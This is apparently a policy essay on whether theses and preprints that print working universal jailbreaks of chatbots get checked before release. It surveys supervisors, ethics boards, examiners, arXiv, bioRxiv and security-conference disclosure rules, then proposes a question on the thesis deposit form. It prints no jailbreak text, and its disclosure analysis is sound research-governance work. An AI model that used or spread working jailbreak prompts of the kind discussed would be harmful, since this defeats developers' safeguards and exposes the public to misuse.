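Lena can publish the dates of her report only if she thinks to make one. Someone else could raise the matter before her thesis comes out, such as her supervisor, an ethics board, her examiners, the repository's staff, a preprint server's moderators or a conference's reviewers. The people who see her prompt early generally have no rule requiring them to ask about it. The leading security conferences have such rules, but they often receive a paper after it is already public.

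### Supervisors and ethics boards

Lena's supervisor is in the best position to act. The supervisor sees the prompt at their weekly meetings, early enough to allow for a 90-day embargo, and probably knows the field well enough to recognise a universal jailbreak. But a supervisor who will co-author the paper also wants it published, and may know little about disclosure.

Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed ten senior and ten junior computer security researchers for *Reflection, Education, Consistency*. Only five of the senior and two of the junior researchers reported any training in research ethics. People who care about ethics were probably more likely to agree to an interview, so the average supervisor of a chatbot thesis may have had even less training.

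University ethics boards, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the US, exist mainly to protect research participants. US federal rules, for example, cover studies in which a researcher collects data by interacting with living people or uses identifiable private information. Lena interacts with three chatbots, so if her university's form asks only about participants and personal data, she can truthfully answer no to every question, and the board will never hear of her project.

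Happe and Cito likewise note that an experiment in an isolated laboratory without human participants typically doesn't trigger a review. Nine papers in their audit might have needed a review, four of them only because their agents reached a test system over the public internet, where an accident could have affected outsiders.

A university could extend its rules to cover any test on a live service that the researcher doesn't own. The board would then see Lena's tests on the two commercial chatbots, but not her tests of the open-weight model on a university computer, even though a published prompt stays usable longest on that model. It would be better to decide which projects need review by what the researcher might publish.

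Boards may also lack the expertise to judge such a project. USENIX, an association that runs a leading computer security conference, tells authors that IRBs are "not expected to understand computer security research well" and that IRB approval doesn't replace an ethical analysis. Hantke and colleagues write that many countries have no such boards.

Timing is also a problem because a board normally approves a plan before the experiment starts, when Lena has no prompt to show it. The board could still approve the plan on condition that she reports any universal jailbreak she finds and leaves its text out of the thesis. Hantke and colleagues mention a 2023 proposal for self-assessment questions about disclosure. Boards could adopt these directly, which seems more practical than recruiting a security expert to every board.

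### Examiners and repository staff

Lena's examiners read her thesis after she submits it and, at most universities, before the public can. By then it is too late for a 90-day embargo, but they can still ask her to remove a page. An examiner who works on language models would probably recognise a jailbreak, but one from another area of computer science might not.

Examiners can also make the problem worse. They can't easily check Lena's success rate without her prompts, so a conscientious examiner may ask her to add them to the appendix. She can instead give the examiners a separate confidential file of the prompts, as Tomas did.

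Every deposited thesis then goes to the repository's staff, who check things like file formats and copyright. Nobody could reasonably expect a librarian to recognise a jailbreak or know whether it still works. But the staff control the last form a student fills in before release, and they could add a question about jailbreaks without needing to understand them.

### What preprint servers look for

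arXiv's moderators are volunteers with advanced degrees in their subjects. According to *Volunteer Moderators*, they make quick checks, and if a submission looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and arXiv posts it. They mostly consider whether it is in the right category and is of scholarly interest.

arXiv can decline a paper at its sole discretion, and its list of possible reasons is not exhaustive, so it could refuse to post a working misuse prompt. The reasons it does list are about quality and honesty, such as plagiarism or a lack of original research. It may also turn away course projects that contain no substantive research. A moderator might therefore reject Lena's paper for being too slight but has no listed reason to reject it for being dangerous.

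Once arXiv has announced a paper, it considers removing it only if the submitter had no legal right to agree to the licence. Lena can't solve the problem by posting a redacted version either, because earlier versions stay public (*To replace an article*). Any useful check has to come before the announcement.

arXiv can set conditions on what papers contain. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computing section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI-generated text that they clearly haven't checked. Evidence could include references to papers that don't exist, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The Next Web reports that a section chair has to confirm each ban and that authors can appeal.

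After the ban, arXiv may require an author's next papers to pass peer review before it posts them. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that this restriction typically ends after three such papers. He described the change as clearer enforcement of existing rules. arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm and through complaints from readers.

Critics doubt that arXiv can enforce the penalty at scale. It received more than 30,000 submissions in March 2026, a monthly record. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that staff would have to judge each case and then handle appeals. If arXiv punished only a few offenders, he argued, the others would have little reason to stop. Sigurðsson himself said that the growing number of papers held for review was already a major strain on staff and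 moderators.

A rule against working misuse prompts would be harder to enforce than a rule against nonexistent references, which a moderator can look up. To find out whether a jailbreak works, the moderator would have to try it on a chatbot, which the developer's usage policy probably forbids, and then judge how dangerous the answer was. A screening tool could pick out passages that look like jailbreaks, but if it wrongly flagged 1% of 30,000 submissions in a month, moderators would have 300 extra papers to examine. Many of them would probably be harmless papers that quote old prompts.

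It would be easier for arXiv to ask authors whether their paper contains a working jailbreak and to penalise false answers. Readers could report false answers, as they already report unchecked AI text. But a one-year ban would deter a career researcher more than it would deter Lena, who may never write another paper.

arXiv has also begun to rely more on people who know the author or the field. Since 21 January 2026, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field (Library Learning Space (2026)). An endorser could ask Lena about her prompts, but she would most likely ask her supervisor to endorse her, so the rule might not add anyone new.

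The biology and medicine preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv already screen submissions before posting them. Staff check for problems such as plagiarism, and outside experts look for material that might pose a health or biosecurity risk. Checking beforehand matters because readers can still open the original version of a paper withdrawn from bioRxiv.

This shows that a preprint server can screen papers for danger without full peer review. But biologists have long had lists of dangerous pathogens and toxins to check a paper against, while AI researchers have no agreed severity scale for jailbreaks. Neither server seems to have published how many papers it has rejected as dangerous, so it's hard to know how well the screening works.

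### What the security conferences require

The leading academic conferences on computer security are USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, NDSS and CCS. The rules for CCS are in ACM's *Call for Papers*. For 2026, the organisers of all four conferences could reject a paper that didn't deal properly with ethics, but they asked authors for different things.

| Conference in 2026 | Who needs an ethics section | What authors say about harm | When authors tell the developer about a flaw |
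|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Everyone | Which harms they have reduced and which remain | As soon as they find it, unless they have a convincing reason to wait |
| IEEE S&P | Everyone, though it may say "None" | How they have dealt with any vulnerability, or plan to | By the deadline for replying to reviewers, with rare exceptions |
| ACM CCS | Authors of papers with potential ethical concerns | How they have minimised potential harm | No separate deadline, but it follows the USENIX policy |
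| NDSS | Nobody, but authors may include one | How they have addressed possible negative consequences | They should report a potentially high-impact flaw or at least discuss a plan to |

These rules could cover jailbreaks. IEEE applies its rules to any kind of vulnerability in a deployed system, and USENIX lists jailbreaks among the attacks that papers can cover. At USENIX Security, IEEE S&P and NDSS, reviewers can refer a doubtful paper to an ethics committee. According to Hantke and colleagues, one or two committee members typically inspect the paper and question its authors. They can recommend rejection, but the programme chairs decide. These reviewers probably have more relevant expertise than anyone else who might check Lena's work.

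The rules change from year to year, though. Hantke and colleagues report that when USENIX made an ethics section compulsory for 2025, it rejected over 20% of papers in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (USENIX, 2026) makes the section optional again for 2027, though USENIX strongly encourages authors to include one and can still reject papers on ethical grounds. USENIX expects established research methods to need little ethical analysis.

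IEEE has become stricter for 2027. Authors must complete an ethics field when they register a paper, and those who develop new attacks should discuss whether and how someone could use them for harm. Someone needs to ask Lena a similar question. NDSS has kept its 2026 ethics rules.

None of this affects a thesis that nobody submits to a conference. Even if Lena submitted hers, reviewers could reject it without discussing the appendix, because ACM treats collections of examples and "trial-and-error probes" as out of scope for its track on the security of machine learning.

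The rules can also take effect too late for a preprint, because USENIX, IEEE and NDSS let authors post one during review. In the second round for IEEE S&P 2026, papers were due on 13 November 2025 and replies to reviewers on 17 February 2026. An author who posted a paper containing a working jailbreak on arXiv on the first date and told the developers on the second would have met the reporting deadline, but the prompt would have been public for 96 days. Reviewers could have rejected the paper over the harm this caused, but the preprint would have stayed online.

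Some conference rules may encourage authors to release their prompts. For 2026, USENIX expected authors to share the code and data needed to evaluate their work with their submissions. Authors could withhold material that attackers might use before defences were ready, if they explained why. But USENIX accepted papers on condition that anything shared at submission stayed public, so an author who gave reviewers a working prompt might have had to publish it. For 2027, USENIX lets authors show such material to reviewers and keep it from the public.

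The new rule is better, but a conference that collects unpublished attacks also has to protect them. ACM (2026) announced in January that intruders had downloaded about 500 files submitted to CCS through HotCRP, the conference's submission system. A university that checks theses for jailbreaks would be safer not collecting the prompts in one place.

### A question on the deposit form

The smallest workable check is probably one extra question on the thesis deposit form, asking whether the thesis or its files contain text or code that bypasses an AI model's safeguards. Students who answer yes would give the date they told each affected developer, or a reason for not doing so, and say whether the public version needs the exact text. The supervisor would confirm the answers.

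The question should be about what the student has done and when, because a date is harder to pad out than a paragraph of reflection. If Lena is asked to reflect on misuse, she might only add a thoughtful paragraph and leave the appendix unchanged. Happe and Cito want conferences to ask "what concrete steps prevent it" instead of who could be harmed. Some of the researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed warned that too much regulation would encourage mere compliance, such as having a language model write the ethics section.

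The deposit form comes too late for a proper embargo. If Tomas first saw the question on 30 April, the day his thesis was due, he could remove the prompt in minutes, but the developers would have had no time to block it. Universities should therefore ask a version of the question when a student registers a project, and supervisors could ask it again once testing begins. The deposit form would then be a final check for prompts that everyone had forgotten.

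The delay would be small for most students. At a university that receives 5,000 theses a year, a question that takes 30 seconds would take students about 42 hours in total. If 20 students answered yes and each spent an hour discussing it with a supervisor, that would add 40 hours of student and supervisor time. Sending every yes to a committee would cause a much longer delay, and some students need their degree quickly to start a job. The library should accept the thesis as soon as the student has removed the text or given a reason for keeping it.

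Censorship is a more serious concern. If the form asked whether the developer had approved publication, it would give AI companies the veto that Anderson refused to give the banks over Choudary's thesis. It should ask only whether the student has told the developer. Even then, a nervous administrator might embargo a whole thesis because of one yes on the form, and students might start to avoid the subject, in which case developers would hear about fewer jailbreaks.

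The best protection against this is to let the student make the final decision, although the form then can't stop someone who is determined to print a prompt. That limitation seems acceptable, because a university that could overrule its students would need people who can judge how serious a jailbreak is, and even Anthropic and the US government couldn't agree on the severity of one.

A determined author could still answer no on the form, or post the prompts on a site without such a question. Lena put hers on GitHub in the same week as her preprint. A strict check could make such posting more harmful, because an author who felt censored might post the prompt with an angry complaint and attract far more readers than the thesis would have had. Misusers might also learn to look on the sites that accept rejected work. An author who answers a question and then decides for herself has less to complain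 about. The form should also include a reminder to check preprints and code folders, since removing an appendix achieves little if the same file is public elsewhere.

The question would most help authors like Lena, who printed her prompts without anyone asking whether she should. Nobody knows how many such authors there are, but a few universities could find out by trying the form for a year. They should publish only totals, such as how many students answered yes, how many of those had already told a developer, and how many then removed the text. If hardly anyone changed their work, the universities could drop the question.
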